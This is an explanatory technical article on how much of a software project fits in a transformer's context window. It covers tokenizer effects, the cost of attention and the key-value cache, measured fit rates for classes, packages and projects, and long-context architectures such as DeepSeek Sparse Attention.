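# Whole-project context for code models: how much of a software project fits in a transformer's window, and whether it needs to

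## How a transformer reads code, and what class, package and project context mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Programmers use these models to complete, explain, repair and write source code. Each model has a context window, which is the most text it can handle at once, but the code of a software system is spread across many files and can be far longer than the window. Whole-project context means giving the model what it needs from all of those files, not only from the one the programmer has open. How hard this is depends partly on how the model works and partly on how programmers divide code into files.

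### Tokens and tokenizers

A transformer works on tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units before the model receives it, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a piece of punctuation. Compilers also cut code into tokens, but they follow the grammar of the programming language. Karmakar, Allamanis and Robbes (2022), in *JEMMA*, a dataset of 50,000 projects in the language Java, print an example method that contains this line:

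```java
width = rc.getMapWidth()/bigBoxSize;
```

A Java parser finds ten tokens in it:

`width` `=` `rc` `.` `getMapWidth` `(` `)` `/` `bigBoxSize` `;`

A language model's tokenizer might make eleven, with ␣ standing for a space:

`width` `␣=` `␣rc` `.get` `Map` `Width` `()/` `big` `Box` `Size` `;`

The tokenizer splits the long names into pieces and joins some of the punctuation, based on patterns in its training text. In byte-pair encoding, the usual method, the tokenizer's makers start with single characters, count all neighbouring pairs in the training text, merge the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues, 2020) showed why this suits code, where programmers invent names all the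 time. A vocabulary of whole Java words had more than 11 million entries and still lacked over 40% of the distinct words in unseen projects. With 10,000 merges, no words were missing, because any unknown name can be split into known pieces. However, the token sequence was 37% longer, which matters because a context window limits the number of tokens.

The number of tokens needed for the same code depends on the tokenizer. On 200,000 Java methods, Karmakar and colleagues found that a tokenizer trained on English text produced 126 tokens for every 100 that a Java parser produced. One trained on code in six programming languages produced 98, and one trained on Java alone produced 85. The Java tokenizer had a single token for the common name `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException`, which less suitable tokenizers split into six. A window of 512 tokens could therefore hold about 600 parser tokens with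 the Java tokenizer and about 410 with the English one. In *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code*, Saad, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured a larger increase on C and C++ code, with sequences about twice as long as a parser's. One of their tokenizers, from the early code model CodeBERT, closely resembles the English tokenizer tested on Java, so most of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the code they measured.

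A project's size in tokens depends on the tokenizer and on how the code is laid out. An extra space between a dot and a method name makes no difference to a compiler, but *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) shows that it can change the tokens `.factor` and `ial` into `.` and `␣factorial`. Tokenizers also treat punctuation differently. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the end of a punctuation mark in Java falls inside a longer token, and found 61 to 65% for six tokenizers but only 25% for that of Google's Gemma models. Newer tokenizers don't always produce fewer tokens. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it warned that the model's new tokenizer could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. At that rate, a window of the same size holds about a quarter less code.

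### What fills the context window

The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one request. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Training may give a model information about a popular library even when none of the library's code is in the window, but it cannot do this for a private project.

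Project code shares the window with the developer's instructions, descriptions of any tools the model may call, the conversation so far, and tool results such as file contents or test logs. The reply also counts against the limit, as does the reasoning that many models write before it. (Anthropic's service doesn't count reasoning from earlier turns, but the reasoning behind a tool call has to stay until the model has dealt with the result.) Claude Fable 5, for instance, has a window of a million tokens and can generate up to 128,000 of them in a single request. Reserving all 128,000 for output leaves 872,000 for everything else. The usable window, the part in which project code fits and the model still works well, is even smaller because accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. This effect is known as context rot.

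Systems differ in how they handle the limit. Users of early code models generally truncated the input, cutting off whatever did not fit. CodeBERT had a window of 512 tokens, so a longer class lost its last methods. With Anthropic's older models, the service returns an error if the input and the requested reply together exceed the window. With models from the 4.5 generation onward, it accepts the request and stops generating if the window fills up. A chat application may instead discard the oldest messages first, including a key file that the programmer pasted in at the start of the conversation.

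### Why a longer window costs more

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The central operation of a transformer is self-attention, which lets information pass between tokens. As Saad and colleagues set it out, each layer computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols, with the vectors of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key:

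attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

This lets the model use a definition from thousands of tokens earlier when it processes a method call, if the definition is in the window.

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, so an input of n tokens requires n² scores. An input of 4,096 tokens, the window of the largest Codex model in 2022, requires about 16.8 million scores. A million tokens, about 244 times as many, require a trillion scores, about 60,000 times as many. Models that generate text compare each token only with itself and earlier ones, which roughly halves both counts and leaves the ratio about the same. A model repeats this work in every layer and in every attention head, one of several sets of comparisons that run in parallel. Karmakar and colleagues gave this quadratic growth as the reason very large windows were prohibitive in 2022.

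Memory is a separate problem. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Serving software therefore stores them in the key-value cache, so that the model does not have to process the whole input again at every step. Its size follows from the shape of the model:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

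The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Key-value heads are the sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 126 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers, 128 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Dividing 16,384 by 128 gives a head dimension of 128, which *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) also lists. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes of cache, or about half a megabyte. At the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 66 gigabytes. A million tokens would take up about half a terabyte. Each request needs its own cache, unless several share the same opening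 text.

These figures already include a large saving, because sixteen attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B share each set of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the cache would be sixteen times as large. A model's number of parameters, or learned values, is a poor guide to its cache size. *Memory Inception* (2026) gives the dimensions of two smaller models. By the same formula, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, with almost four times the parameters, needs only 98.

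The factor of 60,000 overstates the growth in total computation, because much of a transformer's arithmetic processes each token separately and grows only in proportion to the input's length. By a rough count for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming two operations per parameter for each token, attention adds about 2% to that arithmetic at 4,096 tokens. At a million tokens, attention would take about five times as much computation as the rest. Reading the longer input would then take roughly 1,500 times the computation, or six times as much per token. Nearly all of the per-token increase comes from comparing pairs.

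### Methods, classes, packages and projects

Programmers arrange Java code in nested levels. A method is a named piece of code that carries out one task. A class groups methods with the data they use, and usually has its own source file. A package is a group of classes in one directory, and a project is all the source code that a team keeps and builds together, also called a repository or codebase. In their measurements, Karmakar and colleagues counted a class as its entire source file, and a package or project as the sum of its classes. So "class context" means that the model has the whole file in its window, "package context" the whole directory, and "project context" the whole project. The outside libraries that a project imports, called its dependencies, are additional.

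Under Oracle's Java specification, code can refer to other classes in its own package by their short names. To use a class from a different package, a programmer must import it or write out its full name, and the class must be public. Package directories can be nested, but a package `shop.pricing` has no more access to the classes of `shop` than any other package has.

"Package" has a second meaning. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* distinguishes the directory of code that a program imports from the piece of software that a user installs, which it says is mostly the same thing as a project. The two can have different names. For example, people install the image library Pillow but import it as `PIL`. JavaScript programmers mostly use the word in the installable sense, and *About packages and modules*, from the main JavaScript registry, npm, defines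 a package as a file or directory that a `package.json` file describes. A claim that "a package fits in the window" could therefore refer to part of a project or to more or less all of it. Here "package" always means the directory of classes, and "published package" means the installable kind.

A small invented example shows why the levels matter to a model. Suppose that a programmer is writing an invoicing class for an online shop and stops in the middle of a line:

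```java
// shop/billing/InvoiceService.java
package shop.billing;
import shop.pricing.PriceCalculator;
...
invoice.setAmountDue(calculator.
```

The calculator's class is in another directory:

```java
// shop/pricing/PriceCalculator.java
package shop.pricing;
public class PriceCalculator {
    /** Price of the goods, before tax. */
    public Money net(Order order) { ... }
    /** What the customer owes. */
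    public Money gross(Order order, Country destination) { ... }
}
```

With class context, the model has the import line, which gives the name of the calculator's class but none of its methods. `calculateTotal(order)` would be a sensible guess, but the compiler would reject it. Package context adds the other files in `shop/billing`, which helps only if one of them calls the same calculator. Once `PriceCalculator` is in the window, the model has the real method names, but it could still choose `net(order)`, which compiles but charges the customer too little. Only the comments show which method to call. The missing call is a non-local call, one whose target lies in another file, package or library. If the target were in a widely used library, the model might have learned its name in training.

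In this example the correct completion needs a few lines from another package and nothing from the rest of the project. People disagree about whether real tasks are like that, and whether a tool can find the right lines before the correct completion is known. Karmakar and colleagues, who called the difficulty the "out-of-window" problem, saw two possible ways forward in 2022, new model designs for long inputs and methods for selecting the relevant input. Both are now established positions. One is that model developers should enlarge the window until the whole project fits. The other is that a tool should search or compress the project and give the model only the result. A more recent view is that the model should work as a coding agent, a program that searches, opens files and runs code over many steps, and so reads the project in stages. People who hold these three views accept the measurements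 of how large projects are, but disagree about what follows from them.

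## How much of a real project fits in a context window

Early code models had trouble with unfamiliar names until tokenizers solved the problem by splitting names into pieces. In 2022, Karmakar and colleagues argued that the next obstacle was the out-of-window problem, where the code a model needs exists in the project but lies outside the text the model receives. A method from a file outside the window is missing from that text entirely, without even the gap that an unknown word leaves.

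### Fit rates in 2022

Karmakar and colleagues measured 400 of the Java projects in their dataset to find out how much code did not fit in the context windows of the time. They counted the tokens in each method and each source file with the Java parser and with three tokenizers, one trained on English, one on six programming languages and one on Java alone.

They then compared these sizes with five context windows: 256 tokens, to represent a small model; 512, to match CodeBERT; and 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, to match the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex. The fit rate is the share of methods, classes or packages that fit entirely in the window, and it is given as a range because it varies with the tokenizer.

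| | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 94–97% | 99% | 99% or more | 99% or more | all but extreme outliers |
| Classes | 47–59% | 68–78% | up to 90% | about 95% | 97–98% |
| Packages | 30–35% | 42–50% | 55–65% | 69–76% | 81–86% |

For whole projects, Karmakar and colleagues gave the results by number of classes:

| Classes in the project | Projects that fit in the larger windows |
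|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 66–81% |
| 21 to 50 | 14–28% |
| More than 50 | under 6% |

Even the smallest window held more than nine in ten individual methods. Whole files fit less often. CodeBERT's window was too short for between a fifth and a third of classes, and that share dropped to 2 or 3% only with Codex's 4,096-token window. About one package in six was still too long for Codex. Around half of all projects fit, mostly small ones. Karmakar and colleagues remarked that a model would likely be most useful for the projects left out, which are the largest and most complex.

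A fit rate counts short and long files equally, so it can be high even when much of the code lies outside the window. Cheng, Fostiropoulos and Boehm (2021), in *Graph Conditioned Sparse-Attention for Improved Source Code Understanding*, used source files from ten popular Java projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the data-processing system Hadoop. When they cut every file off at 2,000 tokens, the average length fell from 2,133 tokens to 1,358, a loss of 36% of the code. In the 400-project study, about 95% of the classes fit in a window of roughly that size. The samples differ, but both results can hold because a few long files can contain a large part of a project.

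Some code models of the period read syntax trees or graphs instead of plain text, but this doesn't make the input smaller. Karmakar and colleagues warned that trees and graphs of whole packages would grow very quickly. In the files Cheng and colleagues used, adding the syntax tree turned an average of 2,133 tokens into 2,810 nodes.

The 400 projects were also small by professional standards. They came from a dataset of 50,000 projects, ranging from student exercises to industrial open-source software, with an average of about 24 classes and 160 methods each. *Program Decomposition and Translation with Static Analysis* (Ibrahimzada, 2024) measured 20 projects from Apache Commons, a family of well-maintained Java libraries, and found about 3,000 methods in each. 28% of their files exceeded 2,048 tokens with the tokenizer of the code model StarCoder, compared with about 5% of the classes in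 the earlier study. The share of files over the limit ranged from 11% to 48% across the libraries, but only 0.14% of methods exceeded it.

Ibrahimzada also noted files that only just fit in the window, which leave no space for instructions or an answer. The 2022 fit rates are therefore upper limits on what a model could have worked with in practice. By contrast, an average method took up only 5% of the 2,048 tokens.

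### How much a better tokenizer helps

The choice of tokenizer visibly affected these results. CodeBERT and Codex both used English tokenizers, which needed the most tokens for the same code. Training a code model from scratch was very expensive, so their developers started from models trained on English and kept those models' tokenizers.

Karmakar and colleagues report that the Java tokenizer fits "close to 25%" more code in the same window than the English one, but their own figures imply a gain of about 47%. They calculated that a window of 512 tokens holds 602 parser tokens with the Java tokenizer and 409 with the English one. For every 100 parser tokens, the English tokenizer produced 126 tokens and the Java tokenizer 85, which implies a gain of about 48%. The 25% figure may come from comparing 409 with 512 instead of 602, which would be correct if the Java tokenizer produced exactly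 as many tokens as the parser.

Switching from the worst tokenizer to the best raised the share of packages that fit by 5 percentage points at 4,096 tokens and by 7 at 2,048. Doubling the window from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised it by 10 to 12 points, so a better tokenizer helped about half as much. Developers can get the gain from a better tokenizer only once, however, and a tokenizer trained only on Java suits a model that handles only Java. Today's general models have to handle many programming languages as well as ordinary prose.

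### Project sizes measured in tokens

By 2024, some models had windows of 128,000 tokens or more, and researchers began to compare them with whole projects. In *De-Hallucinator*, Eghbali (2024) drew 50 open-source Python projects at random from a curated list. They averaged 488,635 tokens, almost four times GPT-4's 128,000-token window. For models with smaller windows, even the relevant file alone could be too long. The average project had about 13 files longer than 8,192 tokens, and 22 of the 50 had at least one longer than 32,768.

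*DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models write functions for existing software, reports a higher figure. It uses 119 Python projects chosen from the most popular in ten subject areas on PyPI, Python's main package registry. A project's files total 1,147,282 tokens on average, about nine times GPT-4's window. The longest project has 9,263,195 tokens.

The two averages differ by a factor of more than two, even though both samples consist of open-source Python. The method of averaging may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues appear to have averaged over the 2,690 tasks in the test, so a project that supplied many tasks, as a large one easily could, would count many times. The tokenizers may also have differed. The projects Li and colleagues selected do not seem unusual. They averaged 243 files and 45,941 lines per task, compared with 238 files and 46,313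 lines for the 500 projects from which they were selected. In either sample, a few very large projects could pull the average far above the size of a typical one.

Ibrahimzada's figures for the Apache libraries allow a rough estimate without this weakness. Multiplying the number of methods in each library by their average length gives totals from about 6,500 tokens, for the small library Daemon, to about 944,000, for the general-purpose library Lang, with a median of about 280,000. These totals include test code but leave out imports, fields and comments outside the methods, so the full text is longer. None of the 20 libraries would have fit in the largest Codex window.

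### Context windows in late 2026

The leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of a million tokens and a maximum reply of 128,000. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site for models, lists the same window for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a separate input limit of 922,000. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists the same limits for the November version.

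*Long context*, Google's guide for developers, states that many Gemini models have context windows of a million or more tokens. The reseller CometAPI cites Google's documentation for the exact limits of one of these models, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Model | Context window | Longest reply | Room for input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | 872,000, if the longest reply must fit |
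| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 922,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | input and output limits stated separately | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | 64,000 | 136,000, if the longest reply must fit |

All the input figures except Claude Haiku 4.5's are more than 200 times the window of the largest Codex model. Most of that growth had happened by the spring of 2024. *A RAG Method for Source Code Inquiry Tailored to Long-Context LLMs* (Kamiya, 2024) already used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, along with two models whose windows were 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Among the models listed here, the main change since then is that Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer million-token windows.

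A model's context window can be smaller in some products than in others. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a million tokens on its own service but only 200,000 on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Chat applications can be even more restrictive. Android Authority reported a user's complaint that the Gemini app accepted a very large file at the start of a conversation but then retained only about 16,000 tokens. That figure is the user's estimate, and Google's developer service may behave quite differently.

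Two windows of the same size can also hold different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. Anthropic says a million tokens is about 555,000 words with its current tokenizer, introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 750,000 words with earlier models. The same prose therefore takes about 35% more tokens, which the company had given as the upper limit. The change for code could be smaller or larger, depending on how the tokenizer handles indentation, punctuation and invented names.

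### Converting lines of code into tokens

Most published figures for the size of software are in lines, so comparing them with a context window requires a conversion rate, and the available rates differ considerably. Dividing the average number of tokens in a DevEval project by the average number of lines gives 25 tokens per line of Python. Android Authority quotes Google as saying that users can process up to 30,000 lines of code, apparently with a window of a million tokens, which implies a more conservative rate of about 33 tokens per line.

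The Java files that Cheng and colleagues used suggest fewer tokens per line. Those files averaged 2,133 tokens. The same researchers counted lines in ten projects, which had between 181 and 349 lines per file. If the Java files were about as long, they had between 6 and 12 tokens per line. This estimate is rough because most of the projects are different and the line counts exclude blank lines and comments.

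Anthropic equates a million tokens with about 2.5 million characters, or 2.5 characters per token. At that rate, a line of 10 tokens has 25 characters and a line of 33 tokens has 83. Many style guides limit lines to about 80 characters, and most lines are shorter than that, so Google's rate of 33 tokens per line is probably high for ordinary code, perhaps on purpose. Reasonable lower and upper estimates are 10 and 25 tokens per line. The 872,000 tokens that remain in Claude Fable 5.1's window after the longest reply would then hold between 35,000 and 87,000 lines.

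The line counts from Cheng and colleagues cover ten of the projects with the most stars on GitHub in 2021:

| Project | Lines of code, 2021 | Tokens at 10 a line | Tokens at 25 a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3, a charting library | 2,672 | 27,000 | 67,000 |
| Vue, a web framework | 142,670 | 1.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Deno, a program for running JavaScript | 309,239 | 3.1 million | 7.7 million |
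| React, a library for web interfaces | 327,844 | 3.3 million | 8.2 million |
| Flutter, a toolkit for building apps | 911,261 | 9.1 million | 23 million |
| VS Code, a code editor | 1,068,910 | 11 million | 27 million |
| Go, a programming language | 1,696,067 | 17 million | 42 million |
| TensorFlow, a machine-learning library | 2,894,245 | 29 million | 72 million |
| Kubernetes, a system for managing servers | 4,236,562 | 42 million | 106 million |
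| Linux, an operating-system kernel | 21,163,798 | 212 million | 529 million |

Only d3 fits in a window of a million tokens. It is a special case, because its developers keep most of the library's code in separate published packages. With ten million tokens, Vue, Deno and React would fit at either rate, and Flutter only at the lower one. The other five would not fit at either rate. Linux would need at least 21 windows of ten million tokens, or more than 200 windows of a million.

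The exact rate changes the answer only for Flutter. The higher estimates are probably more accurate for all ten projects, since a model that receives whole files also reads the comments that Cheng and colleagues left out. Most of the projects have probably also grown since 2021. Ten million tokens hold between 400,000 and a million lines, so a company's private codebase of several million lines is too large at either rate.

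### Which levels now fit

The change since 2022 is greatest for files and packages. A file of 32,768 tokens, which Eghbali treated as very long, takes up less than 4% of a current window. For packages, the most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues. For each task in DevEval, they combined the part of the current file above the missing function with the other files in the same directory, which is close to package context as defined for Java. This context averaged 53,412 tokens and never exceeded 579,237. Most of the models they tested had windows of 16,385 tokens or less, too small for the average context, and the longest context was more than four times the size of GPT-4's window. That longest context would fit in a window with 872,000 tokens available, with almost 300,000 to spare.

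The Java study suggests the same. Each time the window doubled, another 10 to 15% of packages fit, until only 14 to 19% were still too large at 4,096 tokens. Today's windows are more than seven doublings larger. Some exceptionally large packages probably still don't fit, especially directories full of generated code, but window size no longer limits package context in ordinary projects. A model may not make good use of so much text, however.

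Whether a whole project fits depends on the project. The average project in the dataset behind the Java study has about 160 methods. At the 105 tokens per method that Ibrahimzada measured, that is about 17,000 tokens, so about 50 such projects would fit in one window. Most of the larger projects in that study would now fit too. If their files were as long as those in the popular projects that Cheng and colleagues used, 872,000 tokens would hold about 400 files. A project with 100 classes would then fit comfortably, whereas fewer than 6% of projects with more than 50 classes fit in 2022.

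In 19 of the 20 Apache libraries, the methods total fewer than 872,000 tokens, and only Lang exceeds that. If the missing imports, fields and comments doubled every total, 15 libraries would still fit. The average project in Eghbali's sample also fits, and would even if a newer tokenizer added 35% to its token count. The average project in DevEval has almost 1.15 million tokens, which is too long for the Claude and GPT models in the table and slightly too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It would fit easily in a window of two million tokens, and the largest DevEval project would fit in a window of ten million.

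Large and widely used software is well outside these limits. Cheng and colleagues worked with 28,083 files from their ten popular Java projects. At the average file length, these contain about 60 million tokens, or six million per project. Developers now use models on code of this size anyway. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 on its product page for problems "across multiple repositories and large monorepos" (single repositories that contain many projects). A large monorepo cannot fit in the window all at once, so the model can only work with part of the code at a time.

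Small projects can also exceed the window if their dependencies are counted. Kamiya examined rich-cli, a command-line tool that displays spreadsheets, formatted text and source code in a terminal. It has only 900 lines of Python, between 9,000 and 23,000 tokens, and would fit in a window many times over. It is short because it relies on libraries for nearly all its work. Counting those libraries and the libraries they use in turn, Kamiya arrived at 18 published packages with 217,984 lines, or between 2.2 and 5.4 million tokens. That is 242 times as much code as the tool alone.

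Almost half of these lines belong to Pygments, a library that colours source code in many languages. Leaving it out would not be enough, because the other 17 packages still come to at least 1.2 million tokens. The tool together with `rich`, the library that draws most of its output, has about 20,500 lines and would fit. But a programmer has to know which library matters before leaving out the rest. Kamiya dealt with this by running the tool, recording which functions it called and giving the model only those. This brought the longest request down to about 87,000 tokens.

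It is less clear that dependencies have to fit. For some questions, Kamiya gave the models only the names of the functions the tool had called, not their code. Gemini 1.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4 still named a variable that appeared nowhere in the input, and Kamiya suspected they had learned about the `rich` library in training. A well-known public library may therefore need little or no space in the window, at least if the version in use resembles the one the model learned.

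## The view that the window should hold the whole project

A programmer who can put a whole project in the window does not have to decide which parts of it matter. Several companies build long-context models partly for this reason. The San Francisco startup Magic argued in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) that models would write much better code if they had all of a team's code, documentation and libraries in context, including private ones. According to 杨's report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (2026), the San Francisco company Mirendil holds that more parameters give a model more fixed knowledge, while a longer context gives it more information relevant to the task and makes it less dependent on search tools. Google was early to offer a long context, with the million-token window of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

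### The case against selecting

The startup Subquadratic, which sells long-context models, has made the most detailed case. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), it objects to both usual alternatives. A tool outside the model that ranks, summarises or deletes text may discard something before anyone can tell that the task needs it. The company concedes that a model that loops over the text in many steps often gives better answers, but says this approach is slow and expensive and can still miss things.

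A search tool can also find the right text but leave out the context that made it relevant. According to Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), a retrieved chunk arrives without its position in the project, the code around it or the references that lead to it. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, describes a function that is defined in one file and called from forty others. Tests exercise it only indirectly, and it has to follow architectural rules that no comment mentions. A programmer who wants to change that function needs the callers, the tests and the architecture together, and no single passage contains all three.

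Ramirez and colleagues also appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton about how general methods that learn from more computation keep outperforming hand-built methods in AI. Attention is already a learned form of search, so hand-built search pipelines may be needed only until it is practical for models to read everything. The analogy is weaker for coding agents, since training can also teach a model when to search and which files to open.

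In an interview for *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026), Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, gave a more practical reason. Whedon said that a company filters its data for the questions it expects, so it has to fetch more when users ask something else. Whedon added that business customers typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even with million-token models, and that their applications can improve when they supply much more, but gave no figures for the improvement. These arguments show that selection can lose something important, but how often this happens on real programming tasks has to be measured.

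### Longer windows with exact attention

Getting from CodeBERT's 512 tokens to a million required developers to solve several problems, including how to represent position. The comparison of queries and keys ignores word order, so a model needs some other signal of where each token stands. Most current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If a model was trained only on short texts, the angles of distant positions are new to it, and its output degrades there. YaRN, a widely used remedy, slows the rotations so that a longer text stays within the range covered in training. It leaves the fastest rotations mostly unchanged because they help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart.

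Rescaling lets a developer reuse an existing model, but that model still needs training to use the altered positions. Subquadratic started its June 2026 model, SubQ-1.1-Small, from an existing open-weight model with a window of 262,000 tokens. It extended the window to 512,000, then one million, then two million, with more training on long texts between the steps. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) puts that training at about a trillion tokens. In earlier versions, this training improved retrieval but lowered scores on knowledge tests, and the company needed further rounds of training to restore them.

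Memory was the next obstacle. A million tokens produce a trillion attention scores, which at two bytes each would fill two terabytes for every attention head. An H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashAttention avoids storing all the scores by computing them in small blocks within the chip's fast memory, updating running totals for the weighted average, and discarding each block before starting the next. The result is the same, and memory use grows only in proportion to the input's length. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. When Ramirez and colleagues timed one attention layer on an H100 with a million tokens, FlashAttention-2 took 54 seconds. A model with 60 such layers would need almost an hour on one chip before producing any output.

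Developers can shorten the wait by spreading the text over many chips. In Ring Attention, each chip holds one stretch of the text and passes its keys and values on to the next chip, until the chips have computed attention between all the stretches. This keeps attention exact and reduces the memory needed per chip. The total arithmetic stays the same, and the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

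The key-value cache also has to shrink. Llama 3.1 405B shares keys and values between attention heads. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into a smaller learned vector. Both methods lose some of the detail that separate, uncompressed keys could carry, and neither reduces the number of comparisons the model makes when it reads its input. They also leave the cache too large for the longest windows. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, even with shared keys and values, would need 51 terabytes of cache per user for 100 million tokens, which is the memory of 638 H100s.

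### Layers with a fixed-size state

Mamba and RWKV, two families of models, read the text in order and update a fixed-size block of numbers, called the state, instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, and the model doesn't need a cache that grows with the text.

The drawback is that such layers are good at keeping the gist of a long text but weaker at recalling one exact detail from far back, because the state has to represent everything the model has read. This matters in code, where a method name that is almost right does not compile. *Overcoming Long Context Limitations of State Space Models* examines a related task, joint recall, in which a model has to give the value that belongs to a key in a particular context. This comes up often in code. For example, two classes can each have a method called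 `net`, and the right definition depends on the class. The paper proves that state space models, the group that includes Mamba, cannot answer many such queries in less than quadratic time.

Most developers who use these layers therefore mix them with full attention. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, uses fixed-state layers in three quarters of the model and full attention in the rest. According to *debunking claims about subquadratic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this made the model 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens, but replacing the last quarter as well reduced quality too much. Computation in the remaining attention layers still grows quadratically with context length, so the mixture reduces total computation by a roughly constant factor.

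MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined the two kinds of layer in its M1 model but went back to full attention throughout in the successor, M2. Ramirez and colleagues write that MiniMax did so because the mixed versions, though as good on standard tests, were worse at larger scale on reasoning that links several pieces of evidence, and because the supporting software was less mature. Supporters of long windows for code mainly want models to link distant pieces of evidence.

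### DeepSeek Sparse Attention, step by step

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all tokens but compares each token with only some of them. The simplest kind uses a fixed pattern, such as a sliding window in which each token attends only to the last few thousand tokens. Computation then grows in proportion to the input's length. Because the pattern doesn't depend on content, the layer cannot attend directly to a definition in a file that appeared much earlier in the input.

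DeepSeek Sparse Attention makes the choice depend on content. DeepSeek introduced it by retraining an existing model, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small additional component in each layer, the lightning indexer. For the current token t, the indexer gives every earlier token s a score:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU( q(t, j) · k(s) )

The indexer has a few heads of its own, numbered j. Each head has a short query vector q for the current token, and all heads share one short key vector k for each earlier token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and w is a weight the model derives from the current token. Suppose a programmer has typed `calculator.` and the indexer has two heads with weights 0.5 and 0.8. If the products of their query vectors with the key vector of a token in `PriceCalculator.java` are 3 and −1, that token scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5.

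The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention only on those. At 10 to 25 tokens per line, that is the equivalent of 80 to 200 lines of code.

*IndexCache* (2026) explains how DeepSeek trains the indexer. In a short first phase, the indexer learns to predict which tokens receive the most weight, while the rest of the model stays frozen and runs full attention. In a longer second phase, the selection takes effect and the whole model adapts to it.

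At a million tokens, a token has on average 500,000 others before it. The main attention reads only 2,048 of them, which means about 244 times fewer comparisons, but the indexer still has to score all 500,000. Each score takes little compute because the indexer uses few heads, short vectors and low-precision numbers, though the total grows quadratically with the number of tokens. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that the indexer does as much arithmetic as the main attention at about 52,000 tokens, 16 times as much at a million, and 190 times as much at 12 million.

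If a comparison takes the same compute in full attention as in the sparse step, those figures imply that the complete layer reduces compute by a factor of about 14 at a million tokens, instead of 244. The LessWrong post estimates by a different method that the indexer takes an eighth of the compute of full attention, and notes that DeepSeek's published costs for reading input agree with this. Either way, the saving is around tenfold, which is valuable but doesn't change how compute grows with context length. The key-value cache doesn't shrink either, because each new token may select a different 2,048 earlier tokens.

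Sparse attention is also a form of selection, since a layer can miss something that the indexer scored too low. But the objection to search tools applies to it less strongly, because the model selects again for every token in every layer, using what it has worked out so far. All the text also stays in the cache, so a line that the model ignored while reading one file is still available when it writes a call in another. If a search tool leaves out the file, the model cannot read it later in that request.

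### Selecting without scoring every token

The LessWrong post, which used data up to November 2025, concluded that every supposedly subquadratic method its author knew of was either quadratic in practice or worse than full attention. One commenter asked why nobody had used techniques from vector search, which finds close matches among many vectors without checking each one. Several research groups published methods of this kind in autumn 2026.

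*Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) arranges summaries of the keys in a tree, which each query searches from the top down. A three-level tree with 100 branches at every node is enough for a million tokens. A query that follows the ten best branches each time is compared with 100 summaries, then 1,000 summaries, then 1,000 tokens, which makes 2,100 comparisons instead of a million. Longer texts need deeper trees, so the total computation grows somewhat faster than the length but much more slowly than its square. Millidge added the method to existing models with only a billion tokens of extra training and reports that they kept their performance on retrieval, mathematics and agentic coding.

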